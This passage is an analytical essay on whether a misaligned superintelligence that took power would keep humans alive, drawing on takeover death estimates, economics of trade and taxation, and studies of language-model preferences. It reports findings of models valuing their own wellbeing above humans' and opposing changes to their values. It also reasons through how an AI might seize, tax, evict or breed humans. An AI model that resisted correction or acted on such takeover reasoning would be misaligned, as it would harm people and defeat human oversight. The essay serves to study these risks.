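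### Niceness

In Carlsmith's account of the argument, a utilitarian with unlimited power would be as deadly as a paperclip maximiser. It would be just as deadly if it maximised beauty, friendship or fun instead of pleasure, because existing people won't match the best possible pattern, and the agent wants only to fill the universe with that pattern. A mind could therefore share many human tastes and still be as dangerous as one that likes paperclips.

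Carlsmith suggests that niceness protects people from each other, because nice agents give some direct weight to what others want. If aliens don't want to die, that is a reason not to kill them, whatever one thinks of their way of life. He takes an example from an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped inside a computer that belongs to very slow aliens. Yudkowsky accepted that Fridman, being nice, wouldn't simply slaughter them all to get out. Carlsmith adds that if the aliens were peaceful, didn't suffer and devoted everything they had to paperclips, he thinks Fridman should still mostly leave them alone, even though Fridman likes fun much more than paperclips.

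This kind of niceness is also about boundaries. People in liberal societies tolerate neighbours who spend money on things that seem pointless, but object when someone breaks into a house. An AI with a similar respect for boundaries could use nearly all the matter in the universe, because nobody owns the distant galaxies, and would still have a reason not to touch the Earth. Greenblatt seems to have something like this in mind when he says that people care about more than the final arrangement of matter. Respect for boundaries also avoids the problem of the peaches, because someone who refuses to steal does not first work out whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

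The account has two weaknesses as a source of hope. First, it describes human ethics, and Carlsmith deliberately sets aside whether AIs will have anything like it. Yudkowsky thinks they won't, at least by default and in a form humans would want. Second, boundaries need interpretation. People disagree about whether wild animals own their territory and when it is right to invade a country to stop an atrocity. An AI might respect people's boundaries but consider the sunlight that falls on an ocean to be nobody's property.

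### The weights that language models put on human lives

Researchers have begun to measure how much current language models value human lives compared with other things. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of short descriptions of possible events, drawn from a set of 500, and asked which implied state of the world they would prefer. A model might have to choose between saving a child from a terminal illness and saving the files that make up an OpenAI model from permanent deletion. The team repeated each question many times, with the options in both orders.

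They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that the language model prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two averages differ by exactly the square root in the denominator, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. If no set of averages fits the answers well, the model has no consistent ranking. Larger models fitted better. The largest ones preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* in fewer than one per cent of the triples the team sampled.

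Mazeika and colleagues compared lives by varying the number of people saved, *N*, and fitting a curve of the form *a* ln *N* + *b* for each group. Setting two curves equal gives an exchange rate. GPT-4o treated one life in Japan as worth about ten in the United States. The writer Arctotherium reports in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* that the same work found a ratio of about 20 to 1 between Nigerian and American lives. GPT-4o also appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. The team notes that the model may deny such preferences if asked about them directly.

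These numbers attracted a lot of attention, but they depend heavily on how the question is asked. One critic pointed out that the original question did not say the two events were mutually exclusive, so a model's answer may reflect guesses about what else a rescue in one country implies. When he rewrote the question to remove the ambiguity, the preferences for particular nationalities and religions became much weaker. In one case, GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, had treated $30 as a serious alternative to saving lives, but with the new wording it chose the lives more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Mantas Mazeika replied that the two wordings describe different situations, so the answers needn't match, but he agreed that the models don't have a single utility function. He added that letting a model reason before it answers brings the exchange rates much closer to one. When other researchers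 gave GPT-4o a neutral option, it consistently valued human lives equally.

Mazeika's team had found that the rankings barely changed when they translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, relabelled the options or buried the question in pages of software code. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task the model was doing, which matters more in practice. They asked five models to make such choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task, and collected over 1.2 million decisions. For a typical pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across these settings was 2.47 times the smallest. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did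 so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three settings.

However, the broad order of the 50 outcomes stayed much the same, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings from any two settings. Trhlik and colleagues stress the instability, which matters a great deal for judging whether a model discriminates between nationalities, but the broad order matters more for humanity's survival. An AI needs to value human lives at only a billionth of its resources to preserve humanity, so an error by a factor of two or three in either direction would make little difference.

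A logarithm fitted GPT-4o's answers very closely. Logarithmic value can lead an AI that cares only slightly about humans to give them a lot, but here the logarithm applies to the number of people, which may not help humanity. The natural logarithm of eight billion is 22.8 and that of eight million is 15.9, so an AI that valued *N* living humans at ln *N* would get about 70 per cent of the value of the whole human population from a thousandth of it. It might keep a few million people and have little reason to keep the rest. The logarithmic AI in the earlier example was generous because it had diminishing returns on paperclips, and nobody has measured whether a model has diminishing returns on resources at the scale of a billion galaxies.

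Researchers have also tested whether these preferences affect what a model does. Mazeika's team found that the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility in over 60 per cent of open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which a good outcome, such as saving 1,000 people from a terminal illness or saving 60 giant pandas, follows only if the model does a task well. A model that cared about the outcomes it ranks highly should do better work when they are at stake. The paper reports a gap between the models' stated utilities and their behaviour.

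In most settings, current models' answers give human lives far more weight than a billionth, but it is much less clear that their actions do. Developers also deliberately trained them to give such answers. In Mazeika's work, larger models were more opposed to having their values changed in future. This opposition would make an AI with harmful goals harder to correct, but it might also lead an AI that cared slightly about humans to protect that concern.

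### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt tries to turn considerations like these into a probability. He assumes that misaligned AIs have taken effectively all power, and asks how many people would then die. His chain of numbers runs roughly as follows:

1. There is an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, because they care or because someone else would compensate them for it.
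2. There is a 20 per cent chance that a small motive isn't enough. The AIs might be impatient, locked in an industrial race, or simply never get round to such a minor aim. This leaves about a 70 per cent chance that a small motive exists and suffices.
3. There is a 30 per cent chance that the motive is large, meaning above a thousandth, which improves the odds a little. So does the possibility that the AIs don't want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.
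4. If expansion doesn't kill everyone, seizing and holding power still kills a quarter of all people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction.
5. There is an 8 per cent chance that the AIs actively want to kill many people, or to alter them so much that it amounts to killing them, and a 4 per cent chance that this ends in extinction.

Together these give about a 25 per cent chance of extinction. In the other 75 per cent of cases about 35 per cent of people die, so the expected share of deaths is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or roughly half. All of these numbers are guesses that aren't based on a model or data set, and Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort".

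The fourth step deserves more attention than it usually gets, because slight concern for humans hardly affects it. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for humans would not accept a one per cent higher risk of losing everything. One reader thinks a takeover would probably be very bloody, because an AI with enough working robots could start a nuclear war and rebuild afterwards. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity, and points out that human coups often kill surprisingly few people. His critics answer that coup leaders want a population to rule.

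Other objections concern the first two steps. One commenter describes two ways in which an AI could care about humans and still not save them. It might want to give a small share to everything it cares about, and care about so many things that the humans' share is too small to cover the delay. Or it might consider each block of resources separately and always find a use slightly better than saving humans. She sees no reason to be confident that an AI's concern would instead take the one form that helps. Another commenter thinks that only a tiny fraction of possible minds would respect the preferences of existing agents. If an AI had a decent chance of developing this respect by accident, he argues, alignment would be nearly solved already, because developers would only have to amplify it. Greenblatt replies that humans developed it without anyone intending them to.

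Someone else admits to having no idea how seriously to take any of the percentages, and the changes in Greenblatt's estimates during the discussion support this doubt. He first puts the chance that an AI would be slightly kind, in the sense needed, at roughly 50 per cent. In a later comment he gives a 35 per cent chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping humans alive. He gives a 75 per cent chance that others would compensate it sufficiently for doing so, provided that the AI cares about such deals and nobody offers more for some other outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84 per cent, almost exactly his original figure, though he agrees that they are correlated.

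Most of the optimism in the first step therefore comes from payment, not concern. If we count only concern, at 35 per cent, and keep the one-in-five chance that a small motive isn't enough, humans would survive the industrial expansion for this reason in about 28 per cent of takeovers. Using his earlier figure of 50 per cent, they would survive in 40 per cent.

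## Whether a superintelligence would want things because humans made them

An AI that did not care about humans might still care about what they make. Silk farmers keep silkworms alive without feeling affection for them. The AI's interest in human-made goods could help humans or not, depending on what it wants from the goods.

### Use, information and origin

One person might want a hand-thrown bowl to eat from, another might want it to learn how potters of its time mixed their glazes, and a third might want it because somebody made it by hand.

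A superintelligence could make a lighter, stronger bowl that kept soup hot for longer than a human-made one, so if it cared only about usefulness, it would have no reason to keep the old bowl or the potter. If it cared about information, it would have a reason to keep the bowl for a while. Museums keep originals partly because future instruments may detect something that today's miss, and an AI could reason the same way. Once it had a scan detailed enough to answer any question it might ask, it would no longer have this reason to keep the bowl and could recycle the clay.

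Origin is a fact about the bowl's past. Even an atom-for-atom copy has a different past, so no machine can make what the third person wants. An AI that wants bowls because humans made them would therefore have no use for substitutes. Slight concern for humans doesn't rule them out in the same way, since an AI that likes human-like minds might, as Soares argues, prefer new ones.

A superintelligence that wants bowls because humans made them might be content with those that already exist, or it might want people to keep making new ones. Only the second desire would give it a reason to keep potters alive.

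In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (the blog Afflictor reproduces the passage at length), Bostrom supposes that machine labour is so cheap to copy that wages fall. He suggests that humans might then stay competitive only where customers have "a basic preference for work done by humans". His examples extend beyond crafts to athletes, artists, lovers and leaders. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) makes the same exception in a footnote to its claim that machines could replace almost all human labour.

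Bostrom doubts that a preference for human-made goods would be very widespread. If machine-made goods were sufficiently better, people might prize them more. Some customers might care about the worker's inner life, as a concert audience might want a pianist who feels the music, but engineers could perhaps build a machine with the same feelings. Others might insist on a human regardless, possibly for religious reasons, much as many Muslims and Jews avoid food prepared in forbidden ways.

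Bostrom compares humans with horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 but only 2 million by the early 1950s, after cars and tractors had taken over their work. Owners sold many of them to meatpackers. Bostrom thinks people kept the remaining horses mainly because of a peculiar fondness for riding and racing. He expects they would keep even fewer if someone sold a cheap mechanical horse that ran on hay and felt, smelled and behaved exactly like a live one.

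The customers in all these examples are human. If a superintelligence controlled the world's resources, its own tastes would matter more than theirs. Human tastes are still worth examining first, because humans are the only beings known to value things for their origin, and because a model trained on human writing would have learned about this preference from people.

### How much people care about origin

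Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer (2015), in *The Handmade Effect*, ran four studies that described products as either handmade or machine-made. Shoppers found the handmade ones more attractive, largely because they felt these products symbolically "contain love". This explanation held up when the team controlled for effort, quality, uniqueness, authenticity and the maker's pride. Describing a gift as handmade made shoppers keener to buy it for people they loved, but not for more distant acquaintances. They also paid more for a handmade gift when they wanted to express love than when they wanted the product that worked best.

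Tuba Degirmenci's more recent research on gift buying, described by her university in Brisbane (QUT, 2025), also suggests that the taste depends on who is shopping and why. Emotional language about how a product was made appeals to shoppers who take their time, while those in a hurry respond better without it. An AI that learned this taste from people might have learned an inconsistent version of it.

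Love cannot fully explain why people care about where things come from, because they also care about the origin of things that strangers made. Newman and Bloom (2012), in *Art and authenticity*, ran five experiments on why people value an original artwork more than an identical duplicate. Jarrett (2012), in *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork*, describes two of them. In one, 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. Half of them believed that two artists had happened to paint the same scene, and they gave the paintings similar values. The other half believed that one artist had copied the other, and they valued the copy especially low and the first painting especially high, although both groups saw the same two pictures.

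In the other experiment, 256 people read about a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture. They valued the sculpture much more if the sculptor had worked on it by hand than if machinery had done most of the work. The difference was far smaller for the furniture. Newman and Bloom conclude that people value an artwork both as a unique creative performance and because the artist has physically touched it, an idea psychologists call contagion.

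Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014), in *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, asked 241 people in the United States and India to imagine a machine that makes perfect duplicates. Each person considered one object and rated the original and the copy on three scales: how much money it was worth, how much they would like to own it, and whether it belonged in a museum. The table gives the average of the three, out of 100:

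| Object | US: original | US: copy | India: original | India: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting by a famous artist | 76 | 39 | 70 | 57 |
| President Kennedy's sweater | 79 | 29 | 60 | 49 |
| Dinosaur bone | 84 | 44 | 73 | 45 |
| Moon rock | 80 | 49 | 76 | 44 |

The American respondents rated a perfect copy of the painting about half as highly as the original. The Indian respondents rated it about four fifths as highly, and the difference between their ratings of the two sweaters could have been chance. A second experiment with 609 people replaced Kennedy with each person's favourite living celebrity. This time the Indian respondents clearly valued the original sweater more, though the gap was still smaller than among the Americans.

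The last two rows matter most here. Nobody made the Moon rock, yet people still valued the original far more than a perfect copy. An AI could likewise value objects for their origin without caring whether humans made them. All four objects also appeal to a collector. People value a dinosaur bone even though dinosaurs are extinct, and partly for that reason. In Newman and Bloom's last experiment, the sculptor's touch added even more value when he had made only one copy. An AI that valued human-made goods for their rarity would have a reason to stop people making more of them.

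The taste also covers only some human-made goods. Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People* reports a study in which 37 students read about a student who made an artwork or a tool. In the story, someone made an exact duplicate, and then the original was destroyed. Participants were more willing to accept the duplicate as a continuation of the original when it was a tool. *Mind in the Object*, a set of six experiments on why people value handmade and original objects, offers the explanation that people value an object highly when they see it as symbolic and believe that its maker controlled how it expresses something. Most human-made goods, such as bricks and spoons, would not meet these conditions.

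Finally, a preference for origin depends on knowing the origin. Chicago Booth's *Why We'll Invest in a Banksy* describes how the graffiti artist Banksy had a street vendor in New York sell his original canvases without saying whose they were. The first sale took four hours, and the buyer haggled the price of two canvases down to $30 each. Each was worth at least $150,000 on the art market. The canvases were the same either way, so nearly all of that price came from knowing that Banksy had made them.

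Most of these experiments compared human work with a factory product or a copy, both of which a person had designed. They don't show how people would respond to a bowl made without any human involvement. The preference for human work might be stronger for such a bowl, because the contrast is sharper, or it might fade as people got used to them.

### Whether an AI would share the taste

The human reasons for caring about an object's origin don't transfer easily to an AI. A paperclip maximiser has no loved ones to buy gifts for, and it wouldn't think that a sculptor's touch leaves anything behind except physical traces. But an AI trained on human writing has read many stories about heirlooms, relics and forgeries, and it could acquire a version of this preference along with other human motives. The duplicating-machine results suggest that the preference varies between human cultures, so we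 can't confidently predict which version an AI would acquire, if any.

Many people have taken one experiment to show that current models tend to favor things made by AI over things made by humans. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used 109 products from a shopping website, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each already had a human-written description, which was the seller's text for a product, the abstract for a paper and a Wikipedia plot summary for a film. Five language models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then wrote their own descriptions. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced the seller's text to a plain list of features, and the models worked from that list and the product's title.

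The same five models then had to recommend one of two items, one with the human description and one with a model's. They saw each pair twice, in both orders, because some models tend to pick whatever comes first. Thirteen human research assistants made similar choices without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often each group chose the item with the model-written text:

| Items | Model that wrote the text | Human judges | Language models |
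|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Scientific papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Scientific papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The human comparison matters because if the models write better descriptions, people should prefer them too. For products, people clearly didn't, and Laurito and colleagues take the gap as a sign of bias in favour of text by language models. They worry that people who can't afford an AI to write for them will lose business, and that AI agents might gradually push humans out of the economy. But the comparison is weak, because only six people judged each kind of item. They could also say they had no preference, while the models were asked to recommend one item.

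In the published letter *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) objects that nobody told the models who had written the texts, so the bias may not come from recognising AI authorship. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) defend the comparison by pointing out that the human texts were of the kind people actually use, and that sellers often hire professionals to write them. This is a fair defence of the writing's quality, but it does not answer Yu's point about authorship.

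A re-analysis by Żatuchin (2026), *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, supports Yu's doubt. The same five models had both written and chosen descriptions, so Żatuchin could test whether each model chose its own descriptions more often than other models chose them. After adjusting for each writer's appeal and each chooser's general preference for model-written text, the models' extra preference for their own text averaged 1.9 percentage points across 21,828 valid choices, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

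To see whether this could be luck, Żatuchin reassigned the five choosers' names in all 120 possible ways, so that "own text" usually meant some other model's text. About one reassignment in seven produced an effect at least as large. The data would almost certainly have revealed a preference of five points, but they cannot rule out one of two or three. (An earlier experiment by other researchers did find a larger preference, of about 15 points. There, however, each model was answering questions with the help of a text, and its own text repeated what it already believed.)

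The models therefore seem to prefer a style. Żatuchin also cites a finding that models acting as judges give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. That is a preference about the text itself, so a human who wrote in the same style would presumably benefit as much as a machine.

The experiment also didn't test whether models care who made the goods. Both descriptions in a pair were of the same product, so a model that preferred the AI's description of a teapot was still choosing the same teapot. A recommendation to a customer is also poor evidence of a final goal, because the model was doing a job for someone else. The models tested are now several generations old.

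Researchers could test this directly by showing a model two identical bowls and saying that a person made one and a machine made the other. If the model offered more money for the handmade bowl, it would at least have expressed a preference based on origin, but it might only be repeating what people say about bowls. The evidence would be stronger if the model gave up something else it wanted in exchange for the handmade bowl, when no user had asked for the bowl and nobody would find out.

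### Who would pay the potter

Perhaps no AI needs to share the taste for human-made goods, since people who want handmade bowls can buy them from each other. *Superintelligence 17*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects something like this. He thinks people who work well with smart machines will become extremely rich and employ many others as what he calls personal servants. His example is a doctor whose real work is to be a friend, coach and persuader.

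But customers need money. The reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter describes a world of cheap machine workers and secure property rights. Wages there fall to about the price of a machine that does the same job, which may be less than a human needs to live. Nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, including the AIs themselves if they count as capital. Humans who own some capital become very rich, and the rest depend on charity or redistribution. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* offers a guess that wages have a one in three chance of falling that low within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. It also cautions that low wages need not mean poverty, since people can have other income.

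Humans can't replace that income by selling to one another. Suppose they have savings but no land or shares, and they sell nothing that AIs want. (Whether comparative advantage would leave them something to sell is disputed.) When one human buys a bowl from another, the money stays among humans. When either of them buys food or electricity from an AI-run company, the money doesn't come back. If a fifth of their savings leaves each year, only about a tenth remains after ten years, and people who still want handmade bowls may be unable to pay for them.

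An economy might also stop needing human customers. In *Ascended Economy?*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander develops an idea partly inspired by Nick Land. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and at the end of the chain a mother wants to drive her child to soccer practice. Then algorithms replace the inventor and the chief executive, robots replace the workers, and an automated investment fund buys the shares. Finally, the company switches from making batteries for family cars to making them for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Every step is profitable, but by the end nobody involved wants anything for its own sake.

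In his simplest version, one company turns steel into mining robots, and another uses the robots to produce steel. If each accepts the other's product as payment, they can trade and grow indefinitely without any other customers. Such an economy could build railways and reach other planets without having any use for a bowl.

Alexander doubts that this would happen on purpose, because nobody has a reason to pay for a closed loop. The first companies sell to humans, the next ones sell to those companies, and so on, so every company should ultimately serve humans. Humans should also remain the final owners, because they invested in the first companies. One commenter adds that billions of human consumers would be hard to replace and that the early owners of AIs would be extremely rich.

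An economy could still stop serving humans by accident. Alexander imagines a hundred layers of companies between a mine and a human customer, each serving the layer below it slightly badly. If 99 per cent of each layer's work serves the next, only about 37 per cent of the work at the far end serves a human. He also mentions two pricing algorithms that reacted to each other until they raised the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million. However, he does not predict an ascended economy, because he expects superintelligence to arrive too suddenly for one to develop.

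In the essay, Alexander suggests that a rich philanthropist could set up an automated charity solely to support mathematical research. The charity would be a non-human customer with its own preferences, and its influence would be proportional to its share of the money. Someone could also set up an automated fund that bought only human-made bowls. It would keep paying potters even after human buyers had run out of money, as long as it kept its own wealth.

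All this depends on someone enforcing property rights. If a superintelligence's goals went wrong and it took control, a human's bank balance would be worth whatever the AI chose to honour. Alexander similarly argues that a company told to maximise shareholder value might destroy a continent for profit and kill many of its own shareholders, because nobody told it to keep them alive.

### Three goals about pots

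If the AI itself is the customer and loves pots more than anything else, what happens to humans depends on how its goal describes the pots.

If the AI wants **as many pots as possible**, it is a paperclip maximiser that makes pots instead. The Earth's crust and mantle contain roughly 4 × 10²⁴ kilograms of rock, enough for about that many one-kilogram pots if the AI can turn rock into ceramic. A potter who makes 50 pots a day for 250 days a year makes 12,500. If all eight billion people did this, they would need about 40 billion years to use up the rock, nearly three times the age of the universe. Because potters are so slow, the AI would build factories instead, and the potters would be in the way.

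If the AI wants **the best pots**, it may need far fewer of them, but it still doesn't need potters. If "best" means strong and watertight, its own pots will be better than human ones. If it means the pots that human critics would most admire, the AI needs to know what critics like, which it could store as a model of their judgement. A thousand-year-old Chinese bowl might be better than anything the AI could design, but a perfect copy would be just as good by the same standard. The goal could also still take a lot of resources, since there might always be a slightly better glaze to discover.

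If it wants **as many pots as possible made by human hands**, it does have a reason to keep humans, and in enormous numbers, but no reason to let them live as they like. Our potter works about 2,000 hours a year from the age of 20 to 65 and dies at 80. Averaged over the 80 years she has to be fed, she makes about 7,000 pots a year. Suppose the AI alters people so that they can work 16 hours a day, every day, from the age of five until they die at 65. At the same speed, each makes about 34,000 pots per year of life, nearly five times as many. The AI could then breed people with quicker fingers and no desire to do anything but make pots. Breeders changed the silk moth in much this way, and it now produces far more silk than its wild relatives and can no longer fly.

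The AI could satisfy the wording in other ways. It could prepare the clay, shape it and fire it, and have a person press a thumb into the side of each pot as it passed. Businesses already stretch the word "handmade" in this way. According to QUT, Degirmenci's research found that big global retailers are "strategically hijacking the handmade label". If "human" only meant having human DNA, hands grown in a tank and guided by a computer might count. The AI could also turn the Earth into clay and house the potters in artificial habitats.

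An AI that wanted fewer handmade pots would have no need to breed faster potters, but it would also have much less reason to keep people. If it were content with a million new pots a year, 80 ordinary potters could make them. Out of eight billion people, it might keep a few thousand so that the trade didn't die out, and a few thousand more if it liked different regional styles, but it would have no use for the rest.

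The goal could instead specify pots made by unaltered people who lived freely and chose to become potters. That would rule out the tank and the breeding programme, but the condition about people's lives would then provide most of the protection. An AI that valued those lives only as part of a pot's origin would still have no reason to preserve anyone who didn't make pots. If it wanted as many of these pots as possible, it would also have reason to make sure children grew up wanting to be potters.

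## Whether self-interest would lead a superintelligence to keep humans

An AI that cared about neither humans nor the things they make might still find it useful to keep humans alive. Turchin (2021) wrote *Message to Any Future AI* for a future AI to read, especially an unfriendly one, and he claims in the title that there are "several instrumental reasons" why exterminating humanity is not in its interest. Such reasons hold only as long as the AI has no better way to get what it wants.

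### Trade and comparative advantage

Economists have a famous argument that the strong gain by trading with the weak. It goes back to David Ricardo, who wrote in the early nineteenth century, and it concerns comparative advantage, meaning what someone does best relative to the other things they could do. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky explains it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns:

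| | Time to make 10 hotdogs | Time to make 15 buns | Total without trade | Total with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia makes both hotdogs and buns faster than Sylvania. But Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it needs to make one hotdog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5 in the time it needs, so both gain if Sylvania sells hotdogs for two buns each. Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hotdogs.

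Comparative advantage seems to imply that humans would always have work alongside a superintelligence, because everyone is relatively good at something. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to the economics writer Noah Smith, quotes his view that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AIs became better at everything. Smith argues that something, such as the supply of chips, would always limit the number of AIs, so they would be busy with the most valuable work and leave the rest to humans.

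Suppose an AI can do a bookkeeper's weekly work in one second, and an hour of its time is worth a million dollars in fusion research. One second is then worth about $280, so a firm saves money by hiring a human for anything less than $280 a week. If the AI becomes ten times faster at bookkeeping and no faster at fusion, the most a human bookkeeper can earn falls to $28 a week.

The reply to Smith points to drawbacks of employing humans that the hotdog example omits. An AI might need longer to explain a job to a human than to do it. Workers also use valuable materials and can waste them. If AIs were much safer drivers, a firm might turn down a human who offered to drive its van for free, because a crash would destroy the van.

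*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes jobs that humans may keep for longer. They can use their experience of the physical world to check an AI's work, which matters because unchecked work may create legal liability. They can also decide what the AI should aim for, though the paper calls this advantage "strictly provisional". Neither job would be worth much to a misaligned superintelligence, because it would already have a goal and no court could make it pay damages.

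### When the land is worth more than the labour

Ricardo's argument compares trading with leaving each other alone. As a contributor to *comparative advantage and ai* points out, it doesn't show that trading is better than killing the other side and taking what they have. Trade saves Freedonia one hour. If Freedonia could save two hours by removing Sylvania's people and growing wheat on their land, comparative advantage would give it no reason not to.

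Suppose a person's output is worth 3 units a year to an AI, and the land and energy that keep the person alive are worth 100. The AI gets at most 3 from trading, even if it pays almost nothing. It gets 100 from taking the land and energy, so it takes them.

Something similar happened to American horses after cars and tractors arrived. A horse that does $4 of work a day still has a comparative advantage, because pulling a cart is the most useful thing it can do. But if it eats $5 of hay a day, its owner loses money by keeping it. *on comparative advantage and agi* likewise argues that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but the market price of labour may be too low to live on.

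A rough calculation suggests how much a human would have to contribute to be worth keeping. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. A solar farm of that size would generate about 20 kilowatts on average, 200 times the 100 watts that a human body uses. A person who lives off that land would have to be worth more to the AI than anything machines could do with 20 kilowatts. The AI could use much less land by making food in factories, but making 100 watts' worth of food takes more than 100 watts of electricity, which machines could also use.

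Becoming richer doesn't change this comparison. An AI that cares slightly about humans may find it easier to spare them when it owns a galaxy. But an AI that keeps humans only for their work still needs each of them to produce more than they use, and it must be unable to get the same work with fewer resources elsewhere. Yudkowsky compares humans who hope to buy their sunlight from a superintelligence to someone who plans to get $77 from Bernard Arnault by selling him an Oreo cookie. Even if the cookie were worth $77 to Arnault, he could buy one in a shop for much less.

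Yudkowsky also mentions the European conquest of the Americas, where Native Americans' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to Europeans than Native Americans' land. *Comparative advantage and AI* calls it "wildly mistaken" to say that colonists hardly traded with Native Americans. Europeans did buy furs from them for centuries, but this trade didn't stop settlers from taking their land.

Countries today usually trade with weaker neighbours instead of conquering them. According to *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, this is partly because most of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would need time and effort to rebuild or take over. A superintelligence could replace both, and might prefer its own versions.

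The same post concludes that comparative advantage gives an AI a reason to trade only if humans are already protected by other means. With reliable courts, a human who owned a field could rent it to the AI for up to 100 units and live well without working. Without such courts, the AI might rebel even if it would probably fail. Suppose it gets 3 units from trade, 100 from a successful rebellion and nothing from a failed one. If its utility is linear, it rebels when its chance of success is above 3 per cent. If better technology makes the same land worth 10,000 units, the threshold falls to 0.03 per cent.

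### The ruler who taxes instead of plundering

Kings and dictators have often been strong enough to take everything their subjects owned, but most took only part of it. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) uses the economics of such rulers to argue that a superintelligence could also take only part of what humans own. The AI in his argument gives no weight to human welfare. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and it can either buy the zinc from the humans who own it or steal it.

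He first supposes that governments can still punish the AI. It buys the zinc instead of stealing it if it expects them to punish theft, which they will do if punishing it would harm them less than tolerating it. He then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. If it steals too much, people move to a rival's territory and take their productive capacity with them, so a patient AI steals less.

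In the third case, one AI rules everyone and nobody can leave. Thompson borrows here from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure dictator has an "encompassing interest" in what his subjects produce. If he takes everything this year, they have no reason to work hard next year.

Let *S* be what the AI gets in the first year if it steals everything, *s* what it can steal in each later year, and *T* what it gets every year if it only taxes. Let δ be the value it puts on next year's zinc compared with this year's. It taxes if

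δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The left side is the present value of what the AI loses next year by stealing, and the right side is what it gains this year. Suppose *S* is 10, *s* is 1 and *T* is 6. An AI that discounts each year by five per cent values taxing forever at 120 and stealing at 29. It would steal everything only if it valued next year's zinc at less than 44 per cent of this year's. Thompson expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to be much more patient than that, and he warns that making AIs short-sighted for safety could backfire.

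Thompson's last case adapts Peter Leeson's research on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. The AI has only one chance to take anything. Humans can choose to produce only enough zinc for themselves and offer to make more if the AI pays in advance. The AI can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet, so it pays if it is fairly patient and otherwise ignores the humans.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. In all the cases Thompson considers, though, humans are the only source of zinc. The AI can tax or rob them, but it never evicts them and runs the mines itself. In a footnote, Thompson defends the value of human output by comparative advantage, arguing that a superintelligence would leave the zinc to humans because it would have better uses for its processing power, such as interstellar engineering.

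This defence has the same weakness as Smith's. Running a mine takes very little of a superintelligence's attention once it has designed robots to do it, and the mine may be worth more without the miners. Suppose robots could get 20 units a year from the mines. If the AI seizes the existing zinc, it gets 10 units in the first year and 20 from robots every year after that. It values this at 390, more than three times the value of taxing.

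If the AI cares about the distant future, it now has even more to gain from evicting humans. Their other defences also fail. People who flee can't take a mine with them, and a rival AI has no reason to feed refugees whose work it doesn't need. If the AI wants the land more than the zinc, humans who refuse to make zinc only give it another reason to take the land.

Thompson's argument therefore works best for an AI that can already overpower humans but can't yet replace them. Such an AI might well tax people and keep them healthy enough to work. People would survive under this arrangement, though it might be unpleasant, and Thompson accepts that it includes slavery. It would end when robots could produce more from the same resources than the AI collected in taxes.

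### A negotiated settlement

Humans might still be dangerous to fight even if their work were worthless to a superintelligence. A war would use up or destroy things that both sides want. If both knew how the war would end, they could agree to that result without fighting and share what the war would have consumed.

Suppose an AI is certain to win a war with humans, but the war would destroy 5 per cent of everything it hoped to gain. It should then prefer any lasting deal that gives humans less than 5 per cent. It has no reason to offer more, so what humans can demand depends on how much damage they can do. Early on, they might be able to destroy data centres, power stations and chip factories. An AI that valued each additional resource less than the last would be especially willing to settle.

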